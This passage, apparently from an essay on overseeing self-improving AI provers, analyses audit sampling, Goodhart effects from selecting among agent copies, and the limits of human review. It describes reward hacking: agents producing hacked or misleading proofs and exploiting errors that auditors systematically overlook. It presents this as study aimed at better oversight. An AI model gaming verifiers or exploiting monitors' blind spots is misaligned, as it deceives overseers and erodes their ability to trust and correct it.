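Moya and colleagues tested this on the digit task, where ordinary training had left only 2.2% of answers correct. Starting from the same model, with 30.5% of answers correct, they got these results after 20 rounds:

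| Share of accepted answers audited | Correct with projection | Correct without projection |
|---|---|---|
| All | 97.2% | 98.4% |
| Half | 93.9% | 97.2% |
| A quarter | 95.2% | 96.1% |

Auditing a quarter of accepted answers took 72 audits per run on average, compared with 293 for full auditing. The projection produced correct answers sooner but did not improve the final result. Under full auditing, correctness after five rounds was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% without it.

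A program can check every digit in this toy task, so the audit labels were exact. Builders who had such a program for a real task could use it as the verifier. The experiment is useful mainly because it shows that labels for some of the outputs can be enough to reverse the trend. It does not show how well the method works when an expert needs a day for each label and is sometimes wrong.

### How many audits are enough

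Audits can also serve as an alarm. If a fraction q of accepted proofs is bad and an auditor checks n of them at random, the chance of missing every bad one is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

With 1% bad proofs and 300 audits, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The number of audits needed grows quickly as errors become rarer. If each audit takes two hours, an invented figure, the cost of a 95% chance of finding at least one bad proof is:

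| Share of bad proofs | Audits needed | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 58 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

An alarm of this kind takes about as much work for a system that produces ten thousand proofs as for one that produces ten million. But the audits catch few of the errors that need removing. If 1% of 100,000 accepted proofs are hacked, 300 random audits will find about three of the 1,000 bad ones.

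The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every bad proof. If the auditor misses half of them, the effective rate is 0.5%, and the chance that 300 audits find nothing rises from 5% to 22%.

The amount of work auditing takes also depends on what the auditor is looking for. In the earlier invented example, only 1% of the accepted proofs were invalid, but 98% were of no use to the observer. An auditor who checks only validity needs about 300 audits to have a 95% chance of finding an invalid proof. One who also checks relevance will probably find an unwanted proof on the first try. But relevance is much harder to judge than validity, because a lemma's importance may not be clear until somebody finishes the larger proof.

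### Errors that auditors overlook

An auditor who is wrong at random adds noise, but one who always overlooks the same kind of error creates a second exploitable reward. Suppose that 60% of accepted outputs are correct, 30% are errors that the auditors recognise and 10% are errors that they take for correct work. A correction that removes all the recognised errors, and shares their probability among the remaining outputs in proportion, gives:

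| Accepted outputs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60% | 86% |
| Errors that auditors recognise | 30% | 0% |
| Errors that auditors overlook | 10% | 14% |

The hacked share has fallen from 40% to 14%, which is a real improvement, but the audits measured a fall from 30% to zero. More audits of the same kind will not help, because these auditors accept every remaining error.

Overlooked errors may also take more than a proportional share of the growth in acceptance. The projected correction keeps acceptance growing at the same rate while pushing down recognised errors, and the audit labels don't distinguish overlooked errors from correct work. If a misleading proof is easier to produce than a genuine one, training may favour the misleading one. Moya and colleagues note that their method for estimating h from random audits does not cover systematic labelling mistakes.

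Auditors who work in different ways are less likely to share a blind spot. One might read the formal statement without seeing the proof, while another tries to derive a contradiction from the statement's hypotheses. Builders could also keep some auditors' findings out of training. If those auditors find errors that the training audits missed, the builders learn that the remaining errors are concentrated in the training audits' blind spot.

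### Tests that the agent never learns from

Schaul's observer has two ways to gather such evidence. One is to watch passively, which works only if the relevant tasks come up in the agent's work. An observer waiting for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis can look for one in the agent's output. But if the agent is doing routine arithmetic, its output shows little about whether it could prove a hard lemma.

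In what Schaul calls "copy-and-probe" evaluation, the observer chooses tasks and gives them to a clone of the agent, so the original agent learns nothing from the test. For example, the observer might ask the clone to prove a lemma that mathematicians consider important, or a false statement that looks true.

That protection ends when the results influence which agent continues. If 20 copies can each solve half of all problems and each takes a 100-problem test, the best copy will typically score about 59 by luck alone. An observer who keeps that copy and reports a score of 59% has made a regressional Goodhart error, and a fresh test would give about 50%.

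Repeated selection has a more lasting effect. If the observer keeps the highest scorer, trains 20 new copies from it and tests those, traits that raise the test score survive from round to round, whether or not they serve the goal. The score then acts as a reward, even though the agent never sees it. New questions prevent successive agents from becoming fitted to particular problems, but they don't correct a weakness that every version of the test shares, such as marking a proof correct because it looks professional.

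Once the observer's assessment affects what the agent becomes, the system is no longer closed by Schaul's definition. The assessment can convey little information. Choosing one of 20 copies conveys at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, and ten such choices convey at most about 43 bits. Retraining on the test answers conveys far more information.

Opening the system in this way may well be worth it, but the observer then needs a separate set of tests to measure performance. Even stopping can be a form of selection, because an observer that restarts the run whenever the test result is disappointing is choosing among runs by their scores. The result doesn't train anything if the observer ends a single run and uses the agent as it is.

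### Whether people can keep up

Schaul expects the builders of real systems to keep checking and adjusting them. He suggests letting builders control how often the agent plays each language game, and giving them a readable description of the game and a curve showing the agent's progress. If a game starts to reward bad behaviour, the builders can have the agent play it less often without inspecting every output.

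His reason for studying self-improvement is that data, labels and preferences from people "can only scale so far". Human audits have the same limit, because they are labels too. The self-play prover STP generated 241 million proofs in training. If reviewers spent ten minutes on each of just 1% of them, the work would take about 400,000 hours, or 200 people for a year. Ten minutes would also be far too little for a long research proof.

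The objection is strongest against plans that need people to label a fixed share of outputs, as the audit correction did on the digit task. It is weaker against random sampling, because 300 audits are as informative about a large collection of proofs as about a small one. When many errors have the same cause, reviewers can also save time with an automatic check, like the one LongCat's developers wrote, that can catch many of them at once.

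Irrelevant theorems are harder to deal with this way. A program that could recognise which lemmas matter for the Riemann hypothesis would already have to include much of the judgement missing from the proof count. Without such a program, a mathematician has to assess each new kind of lemma, and the agent can produce new kinds faster than anyone can read them.
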